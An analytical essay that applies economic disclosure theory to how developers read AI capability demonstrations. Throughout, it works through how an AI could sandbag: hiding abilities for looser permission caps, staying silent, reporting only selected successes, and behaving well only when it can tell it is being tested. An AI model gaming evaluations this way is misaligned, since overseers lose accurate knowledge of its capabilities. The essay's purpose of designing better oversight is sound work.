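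But the developer knows only what the AI proves. An AI in this model always prefers a higher cap, since it can ignore any permission it does not want. If proving 0.8 gets an AI a higher cap than proving 1, an AI of capability 1 will prove only 0.8. If the cap never falls as proved capability rises, no AI gains by understating its capability. Bergemann and colleagues show that this condition is necessary and sufficient for AIs to prove their full capability.

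Their Proposition 3 gives the best caps that meet this condition. The result depends on how bias varies with capability across AIs. In the model, the developer knows this relationship but not which AI it has.

If bias falls as capability rises, the ideal cap never falls with capability, and the developer does as well as if it could observe capability directly. In one of the paper's examples, bias is 0.5 − 0.4*c*, where *c* is the AI's capability. The ideal cap is then 0.5 at capability 0.5, about 0.83 at capability 0.83, and 0.9 at capability 1. The strongest AIs gain by proving everything they can do. A weaker, more biased AI would also like the higher cap, but it cannot pass the test for it.

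If bias rises with capability, testing gains the developer nothing over a single cap for every AI. The paper's example is a bias of 0.4*c* − 0.1. The ideal cap then follows capability up to about 0.79 and falls after that. If capability is evenly spread from 0.25 to 1, the best common cap is about 0.75:

| Capability | Bias | Ideal cap if the developer knew the capability | Largest change possible under the best common cap |
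|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

If a developer announced the ideal caps, some AIs would not end up with theirs. An AI of capability 1 would prove only 0.79, because that gives it a cap of 0.79 instead of 0.70. Every AI with a capability above 0.79 would do the same.

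The common cap restricts only the AIs with a capability above it, so the formula sets it at 1 minus the square root of those AIs' average squared bias. With a cap of 0.75, their biases range from 0.2 to 0.3, and that square root is about 0.252. The formula then gives a cap of about 0.748, and repeating the calculation settles at 0.749.

Most of the benefit comes from having a cap at all. With no cap, the developer's average loss from an AI of capability 1 is 0.072. The loss falls to 0.056 if the developer announces the ideal caps and the AI understates its ability, to 0.0547 under the common cap, and to 0.054 if the developer knows the capability. The common cap is slightly too strict for AIs with capability near 0.79 and slightly too loose for those near 1.

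When bias rises and then falls with capability, the best caps combine the two patterns. In the paper's example, bias rises from 0.08 at a capability of 0.5 to 0.48 at 0.75, then returns to 0.08 at 1. As capability increases, the ideal cap rises to about 0.62, drops to 0.52 and climbs to 0.92. To remove the drop, the developer gives a range of AIs the same cap. If capability is evenly spread from 0.5 to 1, AIs with capabilities between about 0.57 and 0.84 all get a cap of 0.57, and above 0.84 the cap rises to 0.92. An intermediate AI has no reason to show a capability above 0.57, but a very capable one does, because proving its capability also shows that its bias is low.

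Economists call this flattening *ironing*. In the general formula, the developer plots squared bias against capability and finds the closest curve that never rises. The fit gives more weight to common capabilities and allows for what each AI can do. The cap is 1 minus the square root of that curve.

A developer could use a more complicated arrangement than asking the AI to show its ability and then setting permissions. For a broad class of arrangements with one round of communication, Bergemann and colleagues prove that the developer can reach any achievable outcome with a rule under which the AI reports truthfully and then acts as instructed. Economists call such a result a *revelation principle*. In the general version, the rule has to prevent an AI from both understating its ability and then disobeying, since the combination might benefit the AI even when neither does alone.

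The principle relies on an idea from the economists Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont, who in 1986 studied what a decision maker can achieve when each type can make only some false claims. One of their conditions is that imitation is transitive, so if level 5 can pass for level 3 and level 3 can pass for level 1, level 5 can also pass for level 1. Without this condition, rewarding truthful reports can create new opportunities to lie. For example, suppose level 3 gets some permission by passing for level 1, and level 5 can imitate level 3 but not level 1. If the developer lets level 3 get the permission by reporting truthfully instead, level 5 can get it too by claiming to be level 3. Abilities that an AI can hide but not fake satisfy the condition, because a stronger AI can pass for any lower level.

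### When a promise makes a difference

*Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2017) compares a decision maker who commits to a reward policy in advance with one who waits for the evidence before choosing a reward. The person holding the evidence wants a larger reward whatever the evidence contains. Under natural conditions on the evidence, both arrangements lead to the same outcome, so the decision maker gains nothing by committing.

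The caps in the software example can also arise without a promise. If all AIs with a capability above 0.749 show exactly that much, a developer that knows this will choose the cap that suits the group, 0.749. If one of them showed more, the developer could suspect that it was the strongest and cut its cap to 0.70, so none of them does this. If the developer wants the information only to set the cap, it therefore gains nothing from a promise.

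The developer may want the information for something else, such as deciding which systems need better protection from an AI of capability 1. In that case, a promise to keep the cap fixed does make a difference. Under a fixed common cap, the strongest AI loses nothing by showing its full ability. If the developer can lower the cap afterward, it will be tempted to, which gives the AI a reason to hide its ability. To keep the promise, the developer must leave the cap at 0.749 even after learning that the ideal cap is 0.70.

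An AI that loses nothing by disclosing has only a weak reason to do so, so the developer may want to add a small reward, such as letting the cap rise gradually from 0.749 to 0.76 as the AI proves more. For an AI of capability 1, this would raise the developer's average loss only from 0.0547 to 0.0550. If higher permissions would be too dangerous, the developer could offer a payment instead.

Hart and colleagues' result also depends on everyone knowing what the evidence holder wants. It does not cover an AI that wants a high estimate for one purpose and a low one for another. A developer could promise such an AI that proving an ability will not reduce its permissions. If the AI believes the promise, it may be left with only the motive to look strong, and the developer could then again treat silence as evidence of low ability.

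### What the model leaves out

Unlike the developer in Bergemann and colleagues' model, real developers don't know how bias varies with capability, and the AI's behavior won't necessarily expose a mistake. Suppose a developer thinks stronger AIs are less biased and gives an AI of capability 1 a cap of 0.9, when its bias is really 0.3. The AI will prove its full ability to get that cap. The developer's average loss is then about 0.063, compared with 0.0547 under the common cap, even though every AI was honest about its ability. Truthful demonstrations show that the rule rewards ability, but they are no evidence that the AI can be trusted with the permissions it earns.

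In the sandbagging example, a single number also represents everything the AI can do and determines its bias. A real AI may prove its skill at programming while hiding its skill at persuasion. The developer would need a separate rule for each skill, and would have none for a skill it had never thought of. The model also assumes that the AI cannot get around its cap. An AI with a hidden ability to bypass access controls might do so, and a schedule based on what it has proved would not prevent that.

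The model also covers only a single decision. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends it to AIs whose abilities and aims change, and whose current behavior affects their later permissions. An AI may accept tighter limits now if hiding its ability will bring it more freedom later, so the developer has to consider the whole sequence of permissions. Tian's results give a reason for granting autonomy in stages, although the best level of autonomy need not rise steadily over time.

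Bergemann and colleagues leave to future work the case of an AI that is unsure whether it is being tested. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, study this problem for an AI's aims instead of its abilities. In their model, the developer cannot limit what the AI does after deployment or punish it. As in the earlier example of 1,000 clean tests, the developer learns nothing if the AI can recognize a test. The developer can do better if it erases the AI's memory between tests and makes the tests look exactly like real work. The AI must then weigh the risk of being caught in a test against the risk of missing its only real opportunity to misbehave.

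This uncertainty can both expose misaligned AIs and improve their behavior. In one version of the model, a misaligned AI gains 3 if it does what it wants in deployment, loses 1 if it does what the developer wants, and gets 0 if the developer does not deploy it. It would accept deployment even if it had to behave well up to 75 percent of the time. A developer that gains 1 from good behavior and loses 1 from bad benefits if the AI behaves well more than half of the time, so it might knowingly deploy such an AI. Chen and colleagues find that the developer must commit to a testing policy in advance to get as much good behavior as possible. It can expose misaligned AIs without that commitment, as long as the AI cannot tell tests from real work.

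## Reading silence when the AI may lack evidence or must pay to show it

An AI that wants to look strong may stay silent because it has no evidence to show, or because the burden of a demonstration may outweigh the gain from a higher estimate. Unraveling then stops early, and a developer who assumes the worst about every silent AI will underestimate some of them. This error is easiest to calculate with the full cipher list, where every score from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

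### When the AI may have nothing to show

Company managers often keep their earnings forecasts to themselves, even though releasing one would change only the share price and not the earnings. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argues that they can do this because investors do not know whether a silent manager has a forecast, and a manager without one cannot prove it. A manager with a bad forecast can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for one who has none.

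Suppose that with probability *q* an AI has evidence, meaning that it can break ciphers up to its true score in front of the developer. Otherwise it can show nothing, however high its score. An AI without evidence cannot prove that it has none, because an AI with evidence can act the same way.

If *q* = 0.75 and every AI is silent, the developer's estimate is 0.5, so AIs that have evidence and score above 0.5 disclose. In the original argument, the estimate for silence would then fall to 0.25. Here it falls only to 0.35, because the quarter of AIs without evidence stay silent whatever their score, and they average 0.5. AIs with evidence and scores between 0.35 and 0.5 disclose next, which lowers the estimate to about 0.334. Further rounds bring it closer to one third, but never below. An AI that has evidence but scores below one third therefore does better by staying silent.

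To find the cut-off for any *q*, call it *x*. An AI with evidence and a score of exactly *x* must get the same estimate whether it discloses or not, so the estimate for silence has to equal *x*. *The Kind of Silence* (2022) refers to this condition as the Dye equation. Two groups are silent. AIs without evidence make up 1 − *q* of the total and average 1/2, and AIs that hide their evidence make up *qx* and average *x*/2. Therefore

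*x* = [(1 − *q*)/2 + *qx*<sup>2</sup>/2] / [(1 − *q*) + *qx*].

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives (1 − *q*)(1 − *x*)<sup>2</sup> = *x*<sup>2</sup>. Taking square roots and solving for *x* gives

*x* = √(1 − *q*) / (1 + √(1 − *q*)).

| Chance that the AI has evidence (*q*) | Cut-off, and estimate for silence | Share of AIs that are silent | Chance that a silent AI scores above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
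| 0 | 1/2 | 100% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 1/3 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.96 | 1/6 | 20% | 4% |
| 0.99 | 1/11 | 10% | 2% |

Silence stays ambiguous even when nearly every AI has evidence. At *q* = 0.96, 4 AIs in 100 have no evidence and another 16 withhold theirs, so one silent AI in five has nothing to show. At *q* = 0.99, it is still one in ten. The cut-off falls slowly because it depends on the square root of the share of AIs without evidence. To lower the cut-off from 1/6 to 1/11, the developer has to reduce that share from 4 percent to 1 percent.

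AIs that truly lack evidence lose the most. They average 0.5, but the developer's rating of them falls as such AIs become rarer, from 1/3 when *q* is 0.75 to 1/11 when it is 0.99.

The formula assumes that strong and weak AIs are equally likely to lack evidence. If weak AIs lack it more often, silence indicates a lower score. For example, if a quarter of all AIs have no evidence, as before, but all of them score below 0.5, the cut-off is about 0.21 instead of 0.33, and no silent AI scores above 0.5. Strong AIs could instead lack evidence more often, for instance if the developer has no way to check the hardest work.

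Honest AIs make silence more attractive to the others. Suppose half of the AIs with evidence always show it, even when their scores are low. Fewer weak AIs are then silent, so silence looks better. At *q* = 0.96, the score below which the remaining AIs stay silent rises from 0.17 to about 0.22. A developer that trains some models to be candid should therefore think somewhat better of silence, and should expect its less candid models to stay silent more often.

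Bad news from another source can lead an AI to reveal that it was hiding evidence. In *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, Jung and Kwon (1988) considered investors who learn bad news about a company on their own. A manager who then reveals that things are not as bad as investors fear must have been withholding information. Suppose that research on similar models convinces the developer that no AI of this kind can score above 0.6. With *q* = 0.75, the cut-off for disclosing falls from 1/3 to 0.2. An AI that scores 0.25 now gains by disclosing, which reveals that it had been withholding evidence.

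### When showing has a cost

Boyan Jovanovic in 1982 and Robert Verrecchia in 1983 studied senders who all have evidence but must pay to disclose it. The cost, *k*, is measured on the same scale as the developer's estimate. If raising the estimate from 0 to 1 would bring the AI an extra $1,000 in a deal, a demonstration that costs the AI $100 has *k* = 0.1.

If AIs below some cut-off stay silent, their average score is half the cut-off. An AI at the cut-off gets its true score minus *k* by disclosing and half its score by staying silent. These are equal when the score is 2*k*, so AIs below 2*k* stay silent. With *k* = 0.1, AIs below 0.2 are silent and the developer should estimate their score as 0.1. With *k* = 0.25, half of all AIs are silent. When *k* is 0.5 or more, no AI discloses, because even a perfect score would raise the developer's estimate only from 0.5 to 1.

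Disclosure costs and missing evidence can lead to similar estimates of a silent AI's score but leave very different risks. If every AI has evidence and *k* is 0.1, every silent AI scores below 0.2. If *k* is 0 and 4 percent of AIs have no evidence, a silent AI's estimated score is 1/6, but there is a 4 percent chance that its actual score is above 0.8. A developer who mainly wants to rule out very strong hidden capabilities should worry more about missing evidence than about modest disclosure costs.

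Only costs that the AI cares about count toward *k*. A long demonstration might use up a fixed allowance of computing time, or keep the AI from another task that would earn it a reward. A failed attempt might bring a penalty. The demonstration might also reveal a method the AI would rather keep to itself. The developer's bill is a separate matter. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested how well AI agents keep track of time, at a total cost of about $93,000. At list prices, 666 of the runs with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost about $12,000, or $18 each. If the developer pays such a bill and the AI has no other use for the money, *k* may be close to zero.

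The AI decides based on what it thinks the demonstration will cost, and it may be wrong. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three agents how long each of 222 tasks would take them, then timed them in separate runs. Most forecasts were too long, and GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, overestimated its time by a factor of about three on average. Suppose the real cost of a demonstration is 0.1 and the developer therefore estimates silent AIs at 0.1. If the AIs believe the cost is 0.3, they disclose only above 0.4 instead of 0.2. Silent AIs then average 0.2, twice the developer's estimate.

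*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that unraveling can still lead to full disclosure when the cost of disclosing varies with what the sender has to disclose. An AI with a low score has fewer and easier ciphers to break, so its demonstration may cost less. Suppose the cost is a quarter of the AI's score. The highest-scoring AI in any silent group then keeps three quarters of its score by disclosing but gets only half by staying silent, so it discloses. The same is true of the highest scorer among those still silent, and unraveling continues to the end. A fixed cost stops unraveling because it is the same for an AI with little to gain from disclosing as for one with a lot to gain.

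Bertomeu and colleagues also treat missing evidence as an infinite disclosure cost. If some senders face that cost, others can disclose for free, and outsiders cannot tell which is which, the result is Dye's model. In less extreme cases, costs vary among senders, and only the senders know them. They fitted this model to company managers' earnings forecasts and estimated that costs were high on average and varied widely. Managers volunteered a good deal of bad news, which they would not do if they all faced the same cost. Costs probably vary among AIs too, and even for one AI from task to task, so a single value of *k* is only a rough guide.

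### Why an AI might have no evidence

The simplest reason an AI may lack evidence is that it lacks the tools to produce it. An AI that knows how to attack a cipher may be unable to do it in a chat window where it cannot run code. If it has the tools for easy ciphers but not for hard ones, it may stop a demonstration halfway for the same reason. Jiang notes that models in which senders have different amounts of evidence reach the same conclusion as Dye's, which is that unraveling fails when a sender cannot prove that it has nothing more.

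An AI may also have no record of what it has done. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long they had taken on 23 tasks they had just finished. With the full transcript, GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were typically off by 7 percent. When the researchers removed timestamps and other clues about time, its answers were typically off by a factor of more than five, and those of GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by a factor of about 2.6. A tool that reported the elapsed time made the answers nearly exact. Running time is not an ability, but the same problem could affect an AI that broke a difficult cipher last week in a conversation it can no longer see.

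The AI may not know what it can do even when its tools and records are in order. Most research on this asks a model for the probability that it will succeed at a task and compares the answer with the result, usually finding overconfidence. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50 percent chance of settling. It gave a probability for each and then worked on them for up to three weeks. The researchers excluded 13 because they were already solved or badly worded. For the other 87, the average forecast was 61.7 percent, and the model settled nine, or 10.3 percent.

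The forecasts were still useful for ranking. In pairs of one settled and one unsettled conjecture, the settled one had the higher forecast about 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures with forecasts of at least 75 percent and five of the other 70.

Overconfidence is less of a problem for reading silence than underconfidence. An overconfident AI that wants to look strong will attempt ciphers it cannot break. Since it has no reason to fail on purpose, the developer can roughly infer the limit of its ability from its failures. Underconfidence produces silence, because the AI doesn't try something it could have done. Khaitan and colleagues could not measure underconfidence because the model listed only problems it expected to solve.

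Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, did measure both mistakes. They gave 100 difficult software tasks to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and had another copy of the same model predict whether each attempt would succeed. After reviewing the finished work, the copies predicted average success rates of 73 percent for GPT, 77 percent for Gemini and 61 percent for Claude, but the true rates were 35, 22 and 27 percent. Across all the ways of asking for a prediction, 62 percent of predictions about failed attempts gave at least a 70 percent chance of success, while only 11 percent of predictions about successful attempts gave less than a 30 percent chance.

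This suggests that an AI that can do a task will not often think it hopeless, at least when someone asks it about that task directly. But when the reviewing copy of Claude Opus 4.5 saw attempts that were three quarters complete, its average forecast of success had fallen to 17 percent, below the true rate. It doubted attempts that later succeeded about as much as those that failed. An AI with such doubts might abandon a demonstration it was about to complete.

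Penalties for failure can also make an AI decline tasks it can do. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose the contracts so that each model could complete about half. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted too many at first, learned from its losses, and was accepting about half by the fifth contract. Its profits rose, but it got no better at telling which contracts it could complete, so it turned down some it could have completed. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and made almost no profit.

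Barkan and colleagues point out that overconfidence also interferes with sandbagging. To hit a particular low score, an AI has to predict which questions it would otherwise get right. If it overestimates itself, it will miss some questions on purpose and others by accident, and score noticeably below its target.

Newer models do better on some kinds of questions. On the 200 questions of *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6's confidence was about as accurate as the one human tester's, measured by the average squared gap between confidence and result. But greater ability does not reliably bring better self-knowledge. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) asked models to predict features of their own answers, such as whether they would find a question difficult or refuse to answer it. The models generally did poorly, and larger or more capable ones were not consistently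 better.

Training can help a model predict its own abilities, though perhaps least for those a developer has not thought to test, where the help is most needed. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73. On topics close to the training questions, the predictions tracked accuracy. On more distant topics, they tracked how consistently the model would repeat its answer, which is a poor guide to accuracy when the model is consistently wrong. Abilities that a developer has not thought to test are likely to be far from anything in such training.

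### Deliberate ignorance

So far, the AI has had no control over whether it has evidence. If it can choose whether to test itself, it may prefer not to know. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite analyzed this choice in 1985 for a seller who can test a product fully or not at all.

Suppose an AI can learn its score by a free test that the developer cannot see. If the developer believes that silent AIs have not tested themselves, it estimates their scores at 0.5. An AI can then test itself in secret, show any score above 0.5 and hide the rest. Half of the time it shows a score that averages 0.75, and otherwise it gets 0.5, so its estimate averages 0.625. This is higher than the 0.5 it would get without testing, so the developer should assume that the AI has tested itself. The developer then has no reason to attribute silence to ignorance, and unraveling continues until silence is read as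 the lowest possible score.

A rule that forces the AI to report every test it runs can undo this. An AI that tests itself now gets its true score, which averages 0.5, while one that does not test gets 0.5 for certain. If testing takes any effort, or if the AI dislikes risk, it will not test itself. Monitoring whether the AI has tested itself has a similar effect, because an AI that is seen not to have done so has a good excuse for reporting nothing. A developer who wants such a rule should therefore also require the test. This is easier for a developer than for a buyer, since the developer usually decides what the AI works on.

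An AI might also choose a test that gives it only partial information, as the sender can in Escudé's model. Suppose that 30 out of 100 AIs can break a cipher, that none of the 100 knows whether it can, and that the developer offers a deal to any AI with at least a 50 percent chance of being able to. With a perfect test, 30 AIs would get a deal. An easier test might pass those 30 along with 30 of the 70 that cannot break the cipher. Each AI that passes would then have a 50 percent chance of being able to break it, so all 60 would get a deal. The developer knows how easy the test was, so it has not been deceived.

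Escudé also works out which kinds of evidence are best for the receiver. The developer does best when the only thing the AI can prove is that it can certainly break the cipher. Passing the easy test is then worthless, so the AI has a reason to take the perfect one, and the developer learns the result. A developer can get close to this by announcing that it will count only a completed demonstration, but an AI that has only partial evidence will then look as if it had none.

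### Making silence easier to interpret

A developer can start by giving the AI whatever it needs to produce evidence, such as a place to run code, records of its earlier work and a way to check its own results, which raises *q*. Knowing what the AI had available also helps, since an excuse about missing tools works only if the developer cannot rule it out.

Asking the AI to try the task is more informative than asking whether it could do it. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) compared models' confidence before and after they attempted a problem. In mathematics, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one 61 percent of the time before the attempt and 77 percent afterward. Kaddour and colleagues found no such benefit for software tasks, where models often accepted plausible repairs that did not work. Asking the reviewing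 model to look for bugs made its forecasts more accurate but raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. Where possible, a self-test should have an outcome that anyone can check, such as breaking a cipher.

The AI may also need many attempts to show an ability. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, tested three models on 100 tasks done by typing commands into a computer. A small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, succeeded on 42 percent of single attempts but solved 85 percent of the tasks at least once in 32 attempts. It often failed to recognize its successes. When it had to choose the best of its 32 attempts, it chose a correct one for only 54 percent of tasks. A developer who allows one attempt, or who sees only the attempt the AI selects, may therefore miss an ability the AI has. But *k* will be much higher if the 32 attempts come out of the AI's own computing budget.

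Developers can also look inside the model. Kale trained simple programs to predict from an open model's internal activity whether it would answer correctly, and their predictions were more accurate than the model's stated confidence. This method might help developers distinguish an AI that doesn't know its own ability from one that is hiding it. But Kale's models had no particular reason to hide anything, and the method might work less well on a model that did.

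A developer can make demonstrations less burdensome for the AI by paying for the computing time, pausing the AI's other work and waiving penalties for failed attempts. Punishing silence is less reliable. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) describes Dye's 2017 result that higher damages for withholding information lead to less disclosure. Buyers who expect compensation if the seller has hidden something will pay a silent seller more, which makes silence more attractive. Similarly, a developer that could reclaim part of the AI's payment after discovering a hidden weakness might initially offer a silent AI more.

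After any such change, the developer has to work out the cut-off again. Bertomeu and colleagues give an equation that combines Jung and Kwon's condition with a fixed cost. For the cipher list, the cut-off *c* is the positive solution of

(1 − *q*)(1/2 − *c* + *k*) = *q*(*c*<sup>2</sup>/2 − *kc*),

as long as *k* is below 0.5. The estimate for silence is then *c* − *k*. The table gives the cut-off, with the estimate for silence in brackets.

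| Chance that the AI has evidence | No cost | Cost of 0.02 | Cost of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.33 (0.33) | 0.35 (0.33) | 0.44 (0.34) |
| 0.96 | 0.17 (0.17) | 0.19 (0.17) | 0.29 (0.19) |
| 1 | 0 (0) | 0.04 (0.02) | 0.20 (0.10) |

Other distributions of scores may allow several cut-offs. In a numerical example from *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026), that happened only when fewer than about 0.4 percent of senders lacked evidence.

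The developer also needs a value for *q*, which it can roughly estimate from the frequency of silence if it has many similar AIs, or one AI with many unrelated skills. When disclosure has no cost, the share of silent AIs in this example is √(1 − *q*). If 30 percent are silent, about 9 percent of all the AIs have no evidence, and the cut-off is 0.23. If disclosure does have a cost, ignoring it would make the developer overestimate how often evidence is missing, because some silent AIs have evidence but withhold it to avoid the cost.

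Suppose that *q* is 0.75 and the cost is 0.1. Reducing the cost to 0.02 lowers the cut-off from 0.44 to 0.35. If the cost stays at 0.1, better tools that raise *q* to 0.96 lower the cut-off to 0.29, but only if the developer also lowers its estimate of silent AIs. If it keeps estimating them at 0.34, AIs with evidence and scores below 0.44 still have no reason to disclose. About 46 percent of AIs then stay silent, compared with 32 percent if the developer adjusts its estimate, and it overestimates the silent ones by about 0.1 on average.

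## Judging evidence that can be only partly checked

An AI that wants to look strong may show the developer only the flattering part of its evidence. Suppose an AI breaks a certain kind of cipher on 20 percent of its attempts. It would succeed three times in three attempts only 0.8 percent of the time, but in fifteen attempts it would succeed at least three times about 60 percent of the time. If it works unobserved and then presents three broken ciphers, the developer can conclude little about its ability without knowing how many it tried.

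### Successes without a count

Suppose the developer thinks the AI is equally likely to be a weaker kind that succeeds on 20 percent of attempts or a stronger kind that succeeds on 80 percent. Three successes in three tries raise the chance that it is the stronger kind from 50 to 98 percent. If the AI picked its three successes from fifteen tries, the chance rises only to 62 percent, because 60 percent of weaker AIs and nearly all stronger ones would succeed at least three times in fifteen tries.

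That calculation assumes the AI could show only three results. If it could have shown more, the developer should assume that it had only three to show. A stronger AI would get three or fewer successes in fifteen tries about one time in a million, so the same three broken ciphers would be almost conclusive evidence that the AI is the weaker kind.

Economists call this kind of choice *selective disclosure*. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) considers a sender who has *N* pieces of evidence and can show at most *K* of them. The sender shows the best pieces, as Milgrom's seller does when there is too much data for the buyer to take in, but here each piece is only a noisy sign of the truth. The researchers measure what the receiver learns by the correlation between the truth and the receiver's response, which is 1 if the receiver learns everything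 and 0 if nothing. The table applies this measure to the two kinds of AI when each can show only one result.

| Tries | Weaker AIs with a success to show | Stronger AIs with a success to show | Chance that an AI showing a success is stronger | Chance that an AI showing none is stronger | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 80% | 20% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 36% | 96% | 73% | 6% | 0.63 |
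| 5 | 67% | over 99.9% | 60% | 0.1% | 0.44 |
| 15 | 96% | nearly 100% | 51% | nearly 0 | 0.13 |

A second try makes the evidence slightly more informative overall. A success is weaker evidence of strength, but a stronger AI rarely fails twice, so an AI with no success to show is probably weak. With more tries, almost every AI has a success to show, and the developer learns very little. Farina and colleagues prove that the correlation always approaches zero as *N* grows and *K* stays fixed.

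They also tested the model on people. Senders could show at most one or at most three pieces of evidence, from a pool that held that maximum number, ten or fifty. Receivers became more skeptical as the pool grew, but not skeptical enough. Their mistakes were about as large when senders withheld evidence as when senders selected it, but selection did more damage because it was much more common. Requiring senders to show the maximum would have changed little in the larger pools, because they nearly always had enough good evidence to do so. A developer who requires an AI to submit exactly three results would have the same problem if the AI had many to choose from.

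### When the developer does not know how many tests the AI ran

The best remedy is to count the attempts. The developer can run them itself, keep a log that the AI cannot edit, or have the AI announce each attempt before making it. If the log contains fifteen attempts and the AI presents three successes, the developer can ask for the other twelve results.

A known limit on the number of tests can be enough to show that no results are hidden. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a sender that runs one public test and may then run more in private, showing only the results it likes. If the receiver knows that the sender can run at most ten private tests, the sender can prove that it is hiding nothing by showing ten private results. Even meaningless tests will do, since they only need to use up the allowance. The receiver, here the developer, can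 then take the results at face value.

The difficulty comes when only the sender knows the limit. Dai and colleagues had in mind drug companies, which must report all their trials but can run some without registering them in advance. They cite a finding that, of 4,209 trials due to report results to the US regulator in 2018 and 2019, only about 41 percent did so within the one-year deadline.

In their model, the mere possibility of private tests can ruin a public one. In an example with 200 AIs, 40 can break a cipher, but none knows beforehand whether it can. The developer offers an AI a small deal, worth 2 to the AI, if the chance that it can break the cipher is at least one third, and a large deal, worth 3, if the chance is at least two thirds. The AIs do best with an easy public test that passes all 40 capable AIs and 80 of the others. Exactly a third of those that pass are capable, so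 all 120 get the small deal, and the average payoff across the 200 is 1.2.

Now suppose that half of the AIs can run one more test in private. Of the 60 that pass the public test and can run a private one, 20 are capable. Those 20 and 10 others pass a somewhat harder private test, and all 30 show the result and get the large deal. The 30 that fail say nothing, so the developer cannot tell them from the 60 that had no private test. Only 20 of these 90 silent AIs are capable, which is too few for even the small deal.

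The AIs can recover some of the loss by choosing a stricter public test, one that passes the 40 capable AIs and only 50 of the others. After the private tests, 30 AIs again get the large deal. Exactly a third of the remaining 60 are capable, so all 60 get the small deal. The average payoff is 1.05, the maximum under Dai and colleagues' formula. An AI in this position would therefore gain from a log that proved it had run no private tests.

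A log makes the results trustworthy, but it does not make the test strict, and here it would bring back the easier test. The developer's suspicion can sometimes lead to a stricter one. Dai and colleagues show that if the number of private tests has no known limit, there is an equilibrium in which the AI runs a public test that settles the question completely. The developer assumes the worst about anything less, so the AI gains nothing by holding back. But there can be other equilibria in which the developer learns less.

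If a developer cannot count the attempts, it can still restrict which ones the AI leaves out. In Jiang's example, a hedge fund manager can drop the start of a trading record but cannot pick out the good weeks. Suppose an AI has to show an unbroken run ending with its latest attempt, and its last four attempts were a success, a failure and two successes. Successes outnumber failures by two in both the last two results and all four. Jiang finds that a sender in this position should show at least the longer run, because an AI with only two results could not show four, and one that shows only two may be hiding a worse record.

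### When proving one ability suggests another

A developer may be able to check one ability but not a related one. For example, it can easily check whether an AI can break ciphers, but no short test can measure an AI's ability to shift people's opinions over many months. If earlier models that were good at one were usually good at the other, the developer should raise its estimate of both abilities when an AI breaks a difficult cipher. The link may be weaker for an AI that had special training in ciphers, since its success could reflect that training rather than general ability.

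An AI may hide an ability it can prove to avoid suspicion about another that it can't. Suppose the AI receives a payment worth 3 for each level of cipher skill the developer estimates it has. If the developer were certain that the AI could also manipulate opinion, it would impose restrictions that lower the AI's payoff by 10. When it is less sure, it makes the restrictions proportionally lighter.

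| Cipher level | Chance that the AI can also manipulate opinion | AI's payoff if the developer knows its cipher level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 10% | 8 |
| 4 | 60% | 6 |
| 5 | 95% | 5.5 |

If the five levels are equally likely, AIs of levels 3, 4 and 5 all break the third block of ciphers and stop. The developer estimates their level as 4 and the chance of manipulation as 55 percent, so each gets 12 − 5.5 = 6.5. An AI of level 4 or 5 would get less if it proved a higher level. An AI of level 3 would prefer to show that its level is no higher, but it cannot prove that it is unable to do something.

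A developer who applied the ordinary unraveling argument here would wrongly read "at least level 3" as "exactly level 3" and put the chance of manipulation at 10 percent when it is 55 percent.

A promise not to reduce the AI's permissions when it proves an ability would help here too. The developer could set the restrictions according to the average chance of manipulation across all five levels (33 percent) and keep them there whatever the result of the cipher test. The AI would then gain another 3 for each further level it proved, so it would prove every level it could.

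An AI that can prove its exact level may still stay silent. *Communication via Hard and Soft Information* (Dasgupta 2023) studies a sender who can either prove a single fact exactly or just talk about it. Unraveling occurs if the sender's payoff meets a condition slightly weaker than *strict quasiconvexity*, which rules out a peak between two extremes. The developer's estimate for a group of silent AIs lies between the levels of its weakest and strongest members. If the payoff has no peak between those levels, at least one of these two members would rather have its true level known, so it proves it. But suppose the developer acts only on its best estimate of the level and restricts AIs heavily if that estimate is above 3. The payoff may then be highest at 3, which is the estimate when AIs at all five levels stay silent. In that case, no AI has a reason to prove its level.

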